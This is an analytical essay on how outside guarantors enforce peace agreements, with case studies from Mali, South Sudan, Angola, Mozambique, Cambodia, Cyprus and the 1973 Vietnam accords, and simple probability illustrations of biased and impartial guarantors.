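Two experiments in Mali provide direct evidence of how people react to an outsider they consider impartial. UN peacekeepers operated there at the same time as soldiers from France, the former colonial power. Nomikos summarises both experiments in the *Conclusion* to a book on UN peacekeeping.

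In one experiment, 512 people in Bamako, the capital of Mali, had to decide whether to cooperate with members of other ethnic groups. Some were led to expect UN enforcement, some French enforcement and some none. Participants who expected UN enforcement were more willing to cooperate than those who expected none, while French enforcement made no significant difference. The UN's effect was greatest among people with little trust in others or in formal institutions, and among those with little contact with other ethnic groups. In follow-up interviews, participants most often pointed to the UN's impartiality.

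The second experiment was a survey of 874 people in eight rural neighbourhoods of Bamako and 12 villages in central Mali. Each read about a typical land dispute that either a UN or a French patrol came across. Respondents thought violence was less likely with the UN patrol, whatever the disputants' ethnic groups.

France differs from the UN in several ways, including its colonial past and its greater readiness to use force, so the experiments alone cannot show that perceived bias caused the gap. Nomikos has some evidence that it did. Across 14 UN operations in Africa, communal violence fell where local people were likely to see the UN peacekeepers as impartial, but not where they believed the peacekeepers were biased. This comparison is cleaner than one between the UN and France because all of these peacekeepers served in UN missions.

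The lesson applies only partly to guarantors, because neighbours arguing over a field, unlike warring parties, do not have to surrender an army first. Nomikos also attributes the UN's reputation for impartiality partly to its reluctance to use force, and for that reason he warns against giving peacekeepers combat roles. A guarantor, however, may have to attack one of the parties, and that party is unlikely to go on regarding it as impartial.

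### Can a patron punish its own client?

The earlier illustration used a single probability of punishment, but a biased guarantor punishes the two parties with different probabilities. Suppose again that keeping the settlement is worth 50 to each side, an unpunished breach is worth 70, and punishment takes away 40, but that either side can now breach. For the settlement to hold, each side must expect a breach to be punished with a probability above 0.5.

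| Guarantor | Chance it punishes the government | Chance it punishes the rebels | Value of a breach to the government | Value of a breach to the rebels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial but half-hearted | 0.4 | 0.4 | 54 | 54 |
| Mildly biased towards the government | 0.6 | 0.9 | 46 | 34 |
| Strongly biased towards the government | 0.2 | 0.9 | 62 | 34 |

A guarantor can favour one side as long as it would punish that side often enough to deter it from cheating. Only a mildly biased guarantor deters both sides. An impartial one fails because it does not care enough to act. One strongly biased toward the government is more likely to punish someone than an impartial one is, but the government can cheat at little risk, so the rebels should refuse to sign.

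A patron can often restrain its client without fighting it, by cutting off money or weapons, and Gelpi's results suggest that states do get concessions from their friends. A patron also has a reason to stay after a neutral state would have left. But if its interest in staying depends on the client remaining in power, it will hesitate to do anything that might bring the client down.

One possible remedy is to pair outsiders with opposite loyalties. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* argues that a mediation team with an ally of each side has advantages that no single mediator can offer. Guarantors paired this way, as Greece and Turkey were over Cyprus, must also enforce the settlement. If each punishes only the other's client, every breach risks a fight between the guarantors, and if one withdraws, its client has no protector.

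### South Sudan's two guarantors

Sudan and Uganda were the guarantors of South Sudan's 2018 agreement, which was meant to end a civil war fought since 2013 between President Salva Kiir's troops and supporters of Riek Machar. Machar became first vice president in a unity government in 2020. Uganda had sent troops to fight for Kiir early in the war, while Kiir's government had accused Sudan of arming Machar.

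The balance between the guarantors did not last. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, fell from power in 2019, and civil war broke out in Sudan in 2023. Uganda was then the only guarantor able to send an army, and it was allied with South Sudan's president, Salva Kiir. When fighting between South Sudan's government and opposition forces escalated in early 2025, Uganda sent special forces to the capital, Juba. Uganda's army chief, Muhoozi Kainerugaba, warned that any move against Kiir would be a declaration of war on Uganda.

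The authorities put Machar under house arrest that March. ABC News' *South Sudan postpones first national elections again, to February 2027* (2026) reports that he and seven others are on trial for treason, murder and crimes against humanity over an attack on an army garrison. They deny the charges. If Machar's followers did break the agreement, a guarantor had grounds to act against them. Ugandan troops may also have helped to keep the war out of Juba. But Uganda's public threat protected only Kiir. Uganda fits the strongly biased guarantor in the table, though Sudan's collapse makes it impossible to say how much of the failure Uganda's bias caused.

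In July 2026 Kiir signed an amendment to the peace agreement allowing elections before the country had a permanent constitution or a census, as Lasuba reported in *President Kiir signs peace agreement amendment clearing legal path for December polls* (2026). In mid-September, Turi and Abdullahi judged in *South Sudan* (2026) that credible elections were no longer possible and urged a shift to saving the peace deal. A week later Kiir dissolved the unity government and the legislature. Xinhua reported in *South Sudan president dissolves transitional gov't ahead of December elections* (2026) that he removed all five vice presidents, including Machar, and appointed caretaker ministers while remaining president.

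On 14 November, South Sudan's electoral commission postponed the national elections from 22 December to 11 February 2027. Clashes between Kiir's forces and Machar's followers had been escalating for months, according to RFI's *South Sudan Postpones First National Elections Until February* (2026). Four days before the postponement, the head of the UN mission, Anita Kiki Gbeho, had called for "continued implementation of the Peace Agreement", but the power-sharing government created by the agreement no longer existed.

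## What can a guarantor do about parties that try to wreck the agreement?

Walter attributes most broken agreements to fear, which a guarantor can ease by protecting whoever has to disarm. *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman 2000, argument first published in 1997) accepts this for some parties but argues that other leaders break an agreement because they want more than it gives them. A guarantor that protects such a leader may only be helping him prepare for war.

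Stedman uses the term "spoilers" for leaders and groups that use violence or obstruction to wreck a peace agreement. Spoilers therefore exist only once rivals have publicly committed to peace. Some sign the agreement and cheat quietly, complying just enough to look sincere while keeping their armies ready to fight. Others stay outside the agreement and attack openly, often by assassinating moderates or timing massacres to coincide with progress in the talks.

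Stedman calls the outsiders who oversee an agreement its custodians. The term covers all guarantors, but also many outsiders who have promised only to monitor. The UN was the main custodian in all five cases he studied, and it had seldom promised to fight anyone.

### Matching the response to the spoiler

Stedman sorts spoilers mainly by what they want. A limited spoiler wants something specific, such as a share of power, redress for a grievance or safety for its followers, though it may fight hard to get it. A total spoiler wants all the power, and no offer or threat will change its aim. A greedy spoiler wants more when the likely losses and risks are low and settles for less when they are high.

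Custodians in the 1990s responded to spoilers in three main ways. Inducement means giving the spoiler what it asks for, whether that is protection, money or recognition. Socialisation means setting rules of acceptable behaviour and using rewards, penalties and steady persuasion to get the spoiler to follow them. Coercion means punishing the spoiler or reducing its ability to do damage. Outsiders have rarely tried to defeat a spoiler in battle, as India did with the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. More often they threaten to withdraw their peacekeepers, or they announce that the process will go ahead on a fixed date with or without the spoiler. Stedman calls this second tactic the departing-train strategy.

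| Type of spoiler | Response Stedman recommends | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Inducement, if the other parties can live with its demands | Force or threats, which may provoke more violence |
| Greedy | Long-term socialisation, with penalties for new demands and some concessions on security | Inducement alone, which encourages it to ask for more |
| Total | Defeat it, or go ahead without it | Inducement, which strengthens it, or a threat to leave, which it would welcome |

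A guarantor may struggle to tell the three types apart because they can all behave in the same way. A party that holds back some of its troops may be afraid, bargaining for a better deal or planning an attack. Suppose a guarantor thinks such a party is equally likely to be limited or greedy. Suppose also that concessions would preserve the peace 90 percent of the time with a limited spoiler and 20 percent with a greedy one, while a firm threat would do so 50 percent of the time with a limited spoiler and 60 percent with a greedy one. Either policy then has a 55 percent chance of success. If the guarantor could identify the type first and respond accordingly, the chance would rise to 75 percent.

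Misjudging the parties can also do more harm than doing nothing. Stedman's starkest example is Rwanda in 1994, where the UN's threat to leave persuaded a hesitant president to comply but encouraged the extremists who were planning genocide.

### UNITA in Angola

Angola's MPLA government and the UNITA rebels signed a peace agreement at Bicesse, Portugal, in May 1991. They were to gather their soldiers in camps, merge some of them into a single army and hold elections within 18 months. Both sides had turned down power-sharing because each expected to win, so the loser would get nothing. Conciliation Resources' *Why did Bicesse and Lusaka fail* also faults the agreement for leaving the transition entirely to the two armed parties.

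UNITA wanted a large UN force, but the Angolan government thought one would infringe its sovereignty. The UN ended up with a small budget, a few hundred unarmed observers and no power to make anyone disarm. By May 1992 about 70 percent of the estimated 160,000 soldiers had reported to the camps, but only 6,000 had left the armies.

Life in the camps hurt the government more than UNITA, because government soldiers deserted and drank while UNITA's stayed disciplined. Generals told UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, that a surprise attack could take the country, and in August Savimbi told officials in Washington what they had said. In early September, American and Portuguese envoys urged both leaders to agree to share power after the vote. Savimbi was enthusiastic, but President Eduardo dos Santos would not commit publicly, and nobody planned for a UNITA defeat.

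Dos Santos won about 49.5 percent of the presidential vote at the end of September and Savimbi 40 percent, so a second round was needed. Savimbi alleged massive fraud, although international observers and the UN's quick count found none. He pulled his generals out of the joint army command, and his troops attacked across the country.

American diplomats in Angola wanted to give Savimbi an ultimatum and back it with military force. Officials in Washington, who had armed and befriended him for years, thought he only wanted a better deal, and they pressed the Angolan government to offer him a share of power. Such an offer might have made defeat bearable if it had come before the election, but after he had gone back to war it rewarded him for fighting. About 300,000 people had died by the time Savimbi returned to talks in November 1993, after the rearmed government had won back territory, the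 United States had recognised it and the UN had imposed sanctions on UNITA.

### RENAMO in Mozambique

RENAMO's brutality had earned it the nickname "Khmer Rouge of Africa". When the UN began work in Mozambique in late 1992, Angola was at war, and UN officials doubted that RENAMO meant to keep the peace. The peacekeepers arrived late, both sides used the delay as an excuse to stall, and RENAMO then boycotted the process for three months.

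The UN had far more to work with in Mozambique than in Angola. It had about 6,000 peacekeepers and eventually spent $800 million. Its envoy, Aldo Ajello, also controlled a $15 million fund from Italy for turning RENAMO into a political party, and could link the money to each step RENAMO took to comply. RENAMO's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, wanted recognition as a nationalist who had fought for democracy. Leaders of neighbouring countries overcame their distaste and received him as one, on the understanding that he would lose this standing if he went back to war.

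The payments kept RENAMO in the process but also encouraged it to make new demands. In October 1993 Ajello used a visit by the UN secretary-general to threaten that the UN would withdraw, and RENAMO renewed its promises. The threat became less believable as the 1994 election approached, since few could imagine the UN spending so much and then leaving before the vote. Four months before the election, neither the UN nor the American embassy had a plan in case the loser rejected the result.

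RENAMO then tried to boycott the election. Diplomats from Zimbabwe and South Africa warned Dhlakama that they would not tolerate it, and the UN and the United States promised to investigate any fraud. RENAMO rejoined the election, withdrew its complaints and took its seats in parliament. Stedman treats this as a success for inducement, but inducement might well have failed at the last moment without the neighbours' warning.

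### Going ahead without the Khmer Rouge

Cambodia's four warring factions signed a peace agreement in Paris in October 1991. In June 1992 one of them, the Khmer Rouge, refused to disarm unless the UN dismantled the existing government's administration. It also read the agreement as requiring the expulsion of ethnic Vietnamese. The deputy commander of the UN force wanted a show of strength. The head of the mission, Yasushi Akashi, and his force commander, John Sanderson, decided against it, partly because they expected the countries supplying the troops to oppose a war.

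The UN mission in Cambodia redeployed its troops to protect the election and held it on schedule in May 1993. China and Thailand, the Khmer Rouge's patrons, supported the vote. The Khmer Rouge stepped up its attacks beforehand but launched no offensive against the election itself. By 1997, internal splits had nearly destroyed the group.

Going ahead without one spoiler, however, made the UN dependent on another, the existing government's party. That party lost the election, organised riots and threatened secession. To avoid a new war, the UN accepted a coalition that gave the party more power than its votes justified. In July 1997 its leader, Hun Sen, attacked his coalition partners and drove their prince into exile. Stedman counts this as a separate failure, in which the party used blackmail to gain a share of power.

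### Is it the type of spoiler or the opportunity?

Greenhill and Major reject Stedman's emphasis on intentions. As Sauzo (2020) summarises their argument, parties respond to the opportunities they have, and they negotiate because of the distribution of power they expect afterwards. On this view, a guarantor should spend less effort judging leaders' character and more making sure that no party can gain by fighting.

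Much of Stedman's own account of Angola supports them. Savimbi went back to war when his army was intact, his enemy's was falling apart and the election had left him with nothing. He could pay for the war with diamonds, and friends in Zaire and the South African forces would supply him. In Mozambique, Dhlakama had only several thousand soldiers in reserve, no comparable income and a former patron, South Africa, that wanted the war to end. Ogutcu Fu also points to the broad support for Mozambique's agreement among the powers that had intervened there. Opportunity alone would have predicted that Savimbi would return to war and Dhlakama would not.

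Stedman's classification of Savimbi is also doubtful. He lists UNITA as a greedy spoiler, but he describes Savimbi as a megalomaniac who saw the war in all-or-nothing terms and believed he had a right to rule all of Angola. That sounds more like a total spoiler. If Stedman could not settle which type Savimbi was with several years' hindsight, a UN envoy could hardly have done so in October 1992.

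The second Angolan agreement is a harder test of Greenhill and Major's argument. The parties signed it in Lusaka in November 1994 to correct the supposed flaws of the first. According to ReliefWeb, it had a flexible timetable for demobilisation, provisions for power-sharing and a UN mission with "sufficient muscle and money". The ceasefire still lasted only four years, which suggests that Savimbi wanted more than safety and a share of office. But his diamonds still gave him some opportunity, though less than before. UNITA finally made peace within weeks of his death in battle in February 2002, which fits Stedman's view that a change of leader can change a spoiler's type. It also fits the rival view, because by then the army had nearly beaten UNITA.

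Angola therefore cannot settle the dispute. The two positions partly overlap, because a greedy spoiler is by definition one that responds to opportunity. They differ on the total spoiler, which Stedman thinks will fight even against bad odds. Opportunity is still the safer guide for a guarantor in most cases, because soldiers, weapons and diamond revenue are easier to observe than intentions. It also draws attention to the agreement itself. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, a research summary, warns that badly designed peace processes can encourage spoiling. An election in which the loser gets nothing is a good example. However, a guarantor that weakens one party may give the other an opportunity to break the agreement. Akashi avoided using force against the Khmer Rouge partly because he feared that the government would then try to win the war outright.

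### How extremists turn moderates against each other

A group too weak to win a war can still wreck an agreement by making the signatories distrust each other. In the model in *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter 2002), an attack by extremists on one side leaves the other side unsure whether the moderate leaders it is negotiating with were unable to stop the attack or chose not to. The extremists are most likely to succeed when the targeted side thinks those moderates are strong.

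An attack damages trust in the other side's leaders more when they are strong than when they are weak, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the public thinks the leaders are equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If they are strong, sincere leaders would stop 90 percent of attacks and insincere ones 30 percent, so an attack that gets through lowers the chance that they are sincere from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. If they are weak, sincere leaders would stop only 30 percent and insincere ones 10 percent. The same attack then lowers the chance only to about 44 percent, because the public expects even sincere weak leaders to miss most attacks.

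Kydd and Walter discuss the result in relation to the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, but it also matters to guarantors. Training and arming a moderate government's police should reduce the number of attacks, but each attack that still succeeds will look more like bad faith by the government. A guarantor can limit the damage by quickly investigating and announcing whether the leaders tried to prevent the attack, though a guarantor known to be friendly with those leaders will struggle to be believed.

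### What a guarantor needs in order to act

A guarantor can't make good use of information it is unwilling to believe. One of Savimbi's senior aides defected and told the United States of a plan to seize the country, but American officials wanted to protect their long friendship with Savimbi. Stedman finds similar habits at the UN, where staff tend to assume that anyone who signs an agreement means to keep it, and negotiators who have spent years on a text are slow to accept that one party wants war.

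A guarantor needs a mandate that lets it judge and respond to violations, and officials who are willing to use it. The UN had little authority in Angola. It had much more formal authority in Cambodia, including control over parts of the existing government, but Yasushi Akashi, who led the mission, used it so cautiously that his head of civil administration resigned in February 1993.

A guarantor's force does not always need to be large enough to defeat the spoiler. In Cambodia it only had to protect the voters and the parties that were keeping to the agreement, and Sanderson even used those parties' soldiers to help guard the election. This approach works only if those parties can defend themselves after the peacekeepers leave.

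Stedman found that the outsiders agreed among themselves in every success he studied. The outsider most likely to break with the others is the spoiler's patron. China and Thailand did not do so in Cambodia, but South Africa did in Angola. While the UN was pressing Savimbi to accept the election results and stand in the second round, South Africa's foreign minister visited him with a plan to shelve the vote and form a government of national unity.

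## Why did three guarantors fail to protect the Cyprus settlement?

Two of the three guarantors in Cyprus were also patrons of the rival communities, whereas South Africa, which undercut the UN in Angola, had never promised to enforce the peace there. Greece backed the Greek Cypriot majority and Turkey backed the Turkish Cypriot minority. The third guarantor was Britain, the departing colonial power. The power-sharing government collapsed within four years of independence in 1960. In 1974 Greece's military rulers overthrew the Cypriot president, and Turkey invaded.

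### The constitution and the treaty

Most Greek Cypriots had wanted *enosis*, or union with Greece. Turkish Cypriots, about 18 percent of the population, opposed it, and many came to favour partition. Greece and Turkey negotiated a compromise at Zurich in February 1959, with the Cypriots barely involved. Cyprus would become an independent state in which the two communities shared power.

The constitution required a Greek Cypriot president and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, each of whom could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Greek Cypriots held seven of the ten ministries. Turkish Cypriots had 30 percent of the seats in parliament and of civil service jobs, and 40 percent of places in the army. Tax laws needed a majority among the representatives of each community. The Basic Articles, which contained the main power-sharing terms, could never be amended. Greek Cypriots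 resented giving a small minority so many posts and vetoes, while Turkish Cypriots saw them as protection against a majority that wanted to join Greece.

Cyprus promises in Article I of the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) to maintain its independence, respect its constitution and prohibit anything likely to promote partition or union with another state. The three guarantors guarantee in Article II the country's independence, territory and security, and the order established by the Basic Articles of its constitution. They therefore guaranteed the power-sharing terms as well as the borders. They also promise to prohibit, so far as it concerns them, any activity aimed at promoting, "directly or indirectly", union or partition. Article III protects the military bases on the island that remained British territory.

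After a breach, Article IV requires the guarantors to consult one another about "representations or measures" to uphold the treaty. If they cannot act together, each may "take action" alone, but only to restore the order that the treaty created. Because acting alone is optional, a guarantor could consult the others and then do nothing, and it would not clearly be breaking the article. The treaty does not specify whether action includes force, who decides that consultation has failed, or what to do if the violator is a guarantor.

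### Collapse in 1963 and Britain's retreat

The two communities quarrelled over taxes, town councils and the army, and at the end of November 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed 13 amendments to the constitution. They would have abolished the vetoes and brought the Turkish Cypriots' share of public jobs closer to their share of the population. Britain had guaranteed the settlement, but its envoy, Arthur Clark, encouraged Makarios to change it and may have helped him write some of the amendments. According to Nicolet's *British Policy Towards Cyprus, 1960–1974*, Clark probably exceeded his authority, though his government had allowed him to put ideas to Makarios discreetly.

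Fighting broke out in December 1963. Turkish Cypriot ministers and officials left the government, and thousands of Turkish Cypriots withdrew into enclaves. The Turkish Cypriot side says the government forced its ministers and officials out. Greek Cypriots have run the recognised state alone ever since. Parliament now has 80 seats, and the 24 reserved for Turkish Cypriots have been vacant since 1963 (Polish Institute of International Affairs, *Parliamentary elections in the Republic of Cyprus*, 2026).

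Britain arranged a ceasefire and held a conference in London in January 1964, but none of the parties would compromise. Britain had troops on its Cypriot bases, but it then decided that it was neither able nor willing to keep the peace itself. It considered a NATO force, then one from friendly countries, which Makarios refused. A UN force took over in March 1964, with Britain supplying the largest contingent. It was to prevent more fighting and help restore normal conditions, but it had no power to put the Turkish Cypriots back in government.

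Britain also stopped believing in the settlement. By the end of May 1964 the prime minister, Alec Douglas-Home, agreed with the Americans that enosis, with some concessions to Turkey, was the best solution. That summer American officials considered encouraging Greek troops, who had secretly entered Cyprus over the previous months, to overthrow Makarios and declare enosis, and Britain supported the idea. The plan failed mainly because Greece would not offer Turkey enough in return. When the Americans suggested letting Greece act without a deal and holding Turkey back, Britain objected, chiefly because it feared losing Turkey as an ally.

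The United States did much of the guarantors' work, although it had not signed the treaty. In June 1964 Turkey prepared to invade Cyprus and cancelled its plans only after a stern letter from President Lyndon Johnson. British intelligence had predicted ordinary manoeuvres, and the staff of Britain's embassy in Ankara were away on a trip to Istanbul. In November 1967 an American envoy again averted war between Greece and Turkey, while the British government was occupied with devaluing the pound.

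### The coup and the invasion

By 1974 a military junta ruled Greece, and Makarios opposed its plans for enosis. On 15 July the junta used the Greek officers who commanded Cyprus's National Guard to overthrow him and installed Nikos Sampson as president. Glafkos Clerides, a leading Greek Cypriot politician, later wrote that the conspirators planned to negotiate a deal with Turkey rather than declare enosis at once. Most of the island would join Greece, and Turkey would get the rest.

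Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London on 17 July and asked to use the British bases for an operation to restore constitutional government. The foreign secretary, James Callaghan, refused. He thought the island needed fewer Greek troops rather than more Turkish ones, and Britain was already pressing Greece to withdraw its officers. The Greek junta refused to withdraw them, partly because it thought a Turkish invasion unlikely. This was an understandable mistake, since the United States had stopped Turkey twice before.

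Turkish troops landed on 20 July. Within days the two sides had agreed to a ceasefire, the junta had fallen and Sampson had resigned. Clerides, who as speaker of parliament was next in line under the constitution, became acting president. Britain then chaired a meeting of the guarantors in Geneva. After Turkish forces broke the ceasefire at the end of July, Callaghan reinforced the UN troops, announced that he was sending Phantom jets and hinted that British soldiers might fire on the Turks.

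The United States refused to support the threat. Its secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, called it "one of the stupidest things I have heard" and offered only diplomatic help. Callaghan told Clerides that Britain was no longer a superpower and could not risk another Suez, the failed British intervention in Egypt in 1956. In mid-August Turkey advanced again and took more than a third of the island. Most Greek Cypriots in the north fled or were driven south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north.

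### Did the treaty allow Turkey to use force?

Turkey says that "action" in Article IV includes military action. This is a reasonable reading, because any state can protest without a treaty, so a right only to protest would add little. Britain's foreign secretary told members of parliament that he supposed Britain also had a legal right to use force. On 29 July 1974 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe described Turkey's intervention as the exercise of a treaty right.

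*International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* (Kareklas, 2022) makes the fullest case against this reading. It cites interviews by the historian Stephen Xydis, in which the Greek negotiators said that Turkey had asked for the word "military" but Greece objected because the UN Charter forbade force without the Security Council's approval. The final text left the word out, although the Turks still had force in mind as a last resort. This account comes only from the Greek side. If it is accurate, the two governments signed a clause knowing that they disagreed about its meaning, so the drafting history cannot show what they jointly intended.

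Kareklas also relies on the lawyer Elihu Lauterpacht, who advised the Cypriot government in January 1964 that the treaty was valid but gave no right of armed intervention. His opinion carries less weight because the government was his client, but that does not refute it. Kareklas argues less convincingly that Turkey should have settled the meaning of Article IV through a clause that sent disputes about military matters to negotiation and, if that failed, to a tribunal. That clause belonged to a separate agreement, the Treaty of Establishment, and by its own wording covered only that treaty. The Treaty of Guarantee has no procedure for disputes.

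Even if the drafters meant to allow force, the UN Charter may override that intention. Article 2(4) prohibits the use of force against other states, and Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over those in any other treaty. Kareklas argues that the ban is also a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot contract out of it. On that view, a clause that expressly authorised an invasion would be void.

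Ian Brownlie, a leading authority on the use of force, disagreed. He thought a state could still agree by treaty to armed intervention on its own territory, as Cuba had with the United States in 1903, long before the Charter. The main question is whether a state can give such consent permanently. If it can, Turkey was using a permission that Cyprus had granted in 1960. If a later government can withdraw consent, Article IV gave Turkey little more than an invitation from the government of the day would have.

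Cyprus also complained that it had never freely consented to the constitution and treaty, which others had imposed on it. But its representatives never claimed that the whole 1960 settlement was void, which would have been awkward because the settlement had created the state.

Turkey's compliance with the procedure is doubtful too. Article IV requires all the guarantors to consult one another, and Ecevit consulted only Britain. An American envoy carried messages between Ankara and Athens, but Kareklas does not think this counts as consultation. Turkey could reply that there was little point in consulting Greece about a coup that Greece had organised.

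Turkey's case is weakest on the purpose of its action, because the treaty allowed it to act only to restore the 1960 order. Ecevit declined to answer when reporters asked whether he meant to return Makarios to power or to withdraw once Turkey controlled the island. By August the junta and Sampson had gone. Arthur Hartman, an American diplomat, thought that their departure, the safety of the Turkish Cypriots and a strong UN resolution gave Turkey good reason to stop. Turkey could answer that Clerides's appointment had restored only a Greek Cypriot government, because the shared one had not existed since 1963. But the remedy under the treaty was to bring Turkish Cypriots back into a shared state. Turkey instead enforced a partition, which Article II had obliged it to prohibit, and in 1983 the Turkish Cypriots declared a separate state that only Turkey recognises.

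The July landing therefore has a serious legal defence, but the August advance has almost none. Many outsiders made the same distinction. The members of the Council of Europe dropped their earlier view after the second advance, and a British parliamentary statement of the 1980s called the extended occupation illegal under both the 1960 treaties and the UN Charter. The Security Council had demanded an end to foreign military intervention on the day of the landing, though Kareklas concedes that its resolutions did not expressly condemn Turkey.

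### The case against Greece and Britain

Greece's breach is the clearest of the three. It had promised to guarantee Cyprus's independence and to prohibit any activity promoting union, but its government overthrew the president to pursue union. If Clerides was right about the conspirators' plan, the plan would have broken Article II twice, by joining one part of the island to Greece and giving another to Turkey. The problem began before the junta, since Greece had already infiltrated troops into Cyprus when the junta seized power in 1967.

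Critics fault Britain mostly for failing to act. A House of Commons committee concluded in 1976 that Britain had had the legal right, the moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene. Hugh Foot, who had signed the treaty for Britain, told the House of Lords in 1983 that he had watched later events "with dismay and shame". Nicolet blames Britain for retreating in 1964, but thinks that it had too few troops to act forcefully without the other guarantors, and that only a joint British and American threat might have stopped Turkey in 1974.

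The two verdicts partly concern different tasks. The committee criticised Britain for not acting alongside Turkey against Sampson's regime, which would have been fairly easy. Stopping the Turkish army in August would have been much harder. A joint operation in July might have kept Turkey to the treaty's purpose, because British troops would have been present when the fighting ended. But it might equally have given British approval to a Turkish occupation.

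A more serious charge is that Britain itself broke the treaty. Michael, in *The British role in creating Greek-Turkish Divisions in Colonial Cyprus*, argues that Britain violated Article II because its support for the Turkish invasion was an "indirect" way of promoting partition. Much of his evidence concerns Kissinger, because he assumes that Britain generally followed the American lead. He also acknowledges that historians such as Jan Asmussen, working from released documents, found no significant British or American involvement. Britain's refusal to lend Turkey its bases and its threat to fire on Turkish troops are hard to reconcile with his account. There is better evidence that Britain was disloyal to the treaty in 1964, when it was willing to back Greece instead, by supporting a Greek overthrow of Makarios and union with Greece.

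### Why three guarantors gave so little protection

Each crisis left the settlement depending on a guarantor that was unwilling to defend it or wanted to replace it.

| Breach | Greece | Turkey | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of power-sharing, 1963–64 | Secretly sent troops to Cyprus | Prepared to invade until the United States objected | Arranged a ceasefire, then handed peacekeeping to the UN |
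| Coup, July 1974 | Organised it | Landed troops and kept them there | Pressed Greece to withdraw its officers and refused to join Turkey |
| Second advance, August 1974 | Left NATO's military command but did not fight | Carried it out | Hinted at force, then backed down without American support |

Three guarantors can fail to deter a breach if some of them are unlikely to punish the violator. In the earlier illustration, a party kept the settlement only if it expected the chance of punishment for a breach to be above 50 percent. If three guarantors each have a 40 percent chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is 78 percent. But Greece was very unlikely to punish Greek Cypriots. If Greece's chance of acting is zero, an unwilling Britain's is 10 percent and Turkey's is still 40 percent, the combined chance falls to 46 percent, which is too low to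 deter a breach. If Turkey is the violator and Greece and Britain each have a 10 percent chance of acting, the combined chance is only 19 percent.

Even these figures overstate the protection the guarantors offered, because they count any punishment as a defence of the settlement. Turkey was the guarantor most likely to act, but it preferred a division of the island to the 1960 constitution. A biased guarantor can still be useful if it will restrain its own side, but neither Greece nor Turkey reliably did so in Cyprus. Each community could also hope that its patron would win it something better than power-sharing, which gave it less reason to compromise.

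The treaty left the guarantors to judge and discipline one another. It named no court or outside body to decide who had broken the terms, whether a guarantor's action stayed within its permitted purpose, or when its troops must leave. The United States could restrain Greece and Turkey because both depended on it as NATO allies, but it acted to protect the alliance and had no duty to protect the constitution. A better treaty might not have saved power-sharing. Nicolet concludes that most of Cyprus's problems came from within, and the constitution failed before any guarantor used force.

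### Guarantees in the present talks

The treaty is still in force, and the two sides learned opposite lessons from its failure. Greek Cypriots remember that Turkey, one of the guarantors, used Article IV to justify its invasion in 1974. Turkish Cypriots credit Turkish troops with their safety since then, and remember that none of the guarantors preserved their place in government in 1963.

The president of Cyprus, Nikos Christodoulides, wants the guarantees abolished and Turkish troops withdrawn, which he described in Politis' *‘My Remarks Were Not an Answer to Erhürman’* as the long-standing Greek Cypriot position. The Turkish Cypriot leader, Tufan Erhürman, insists that Turkey is and will remain the guarantor of the whole island. He told reporters, according to Politis' *Erhürman*, that the presence of Israeli, American and European forces in the south made Turkey's role more necessary.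 His foreign minister, Tahsin Ertuğruloğlu, said in July 2026 that neither Turkey nor the Turkish Cypriots would accept any arrangement that ended Turkey's rights under the treaty, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish Cyprus vows to preserve Türkiye's guarantor role* (2026).

Negotiators came closest to replacing the guarantees in 2017 at Crans-Montana in Switzerland. According to *Any NATO involvement clashes with the Guterres Framework* (2026), by the Greek Cypriot opposition party AKEL, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed ending the guarantees and the right of unilateral intervention, withdrawing Turkish troops within a short period and creating a mechanism to oversee the settlement. The talks collapsed, although Britain, like Greece, had supported abolishing the guarantees. *Christodoulides’ Bases Remarks Test Limits of Policy and Law*, an opinion article in Politis,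 warns that Britain might reconsider its support if Cyprus also demands the removal of the British bases.

A more recent idea is to give NATO a security role. AKEL rejects this because the party wants no outside guardians. Ertuğruloğlu also rejects it, saying in Daily Sabah's *Turkish Cypriot FM rules out alternatives to Türkiye's guarantorship* that no other guarantee would be as secure or legitimate as Turkey's.

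The leaders have had more success agreeing on a general aim. The UN Good Offices Mission's *Personal Envoy Hosts Meeting with Both Cypriot Leaders* (2025) records that in December 2025 they reaffirmed that they wanted a comprehensive solution with political equality. Guterres visited the island in July 2026 and said he would convene both sides and the three guarantors again, but only after "adequate preparations" on trust, method and substance. The two leaders already disagreed about the order of steps. Politis' *Guterres* reports that Erhürman wanted them to carry out confidence-building measures before formal talks, while Christodoulides said the wider meeting did not depend on progress on these measures.

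A proposed meeting with Guterres in New York fell through in September, and the two leaders gave different accounts of why, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides, Erhurman clash over failed New York meeting* (2026). On 9 November they agreed to open two new crossing points between north and south, the first since 2018. Guterres is due to host them in New York on 10 December, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York* reports. His successor, whom UN members have not yet chosen, takes over on 1 January.

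## Why did the United States not enforce the 1973 Paris agreement on Vietnam?

South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, relied mainly on private letters from Richard Nixon, rather than a published treaty like the one in which Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed Cyprus. Nixon promised in the letters to retaliate if communist North Vietnam broke the Paris agreement of January 1973. Both Vietnams began violating it almost at once. The North conquered the South in April 1975, and the United States did not intervene.

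### What the parties signed

The United States, the two Vietnams and the southern communists' Provisional Revolutionary Government signed the agreement on 27 January 1973. American troops had 60 days to leave, and North Vietnam was to release its American prisoners over the same period. The ceasefire left each army where it stood, so Northern troops could stay in the South. Estimates of their number range from 140,000 to 300,000, according to the *Preface* to the State Department Office of the Historian's documents on the negotiations. Neither side was to bring more soldiers into the South, and each could replace weapons only one for one, but the agreement did not limit what the Soviet Union and China could send to the North.

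The agreement provided for power-sharing through a National Council of National Reconciliation and Concord, with members from Thieu's government, the southern communists and a neutral group. The council was to organise elections but had no power to govern. It could act only if all its members agreed, so Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told Thieu that he had an absolute veto. Thieu still saw it as the first step towards a communist government. At his urging American negotiators weakened it further, and the parties never set it up. After the signing Thieu refused to negotiate with the communists, to let them operate in the South, to form a coalition or to give up territory.

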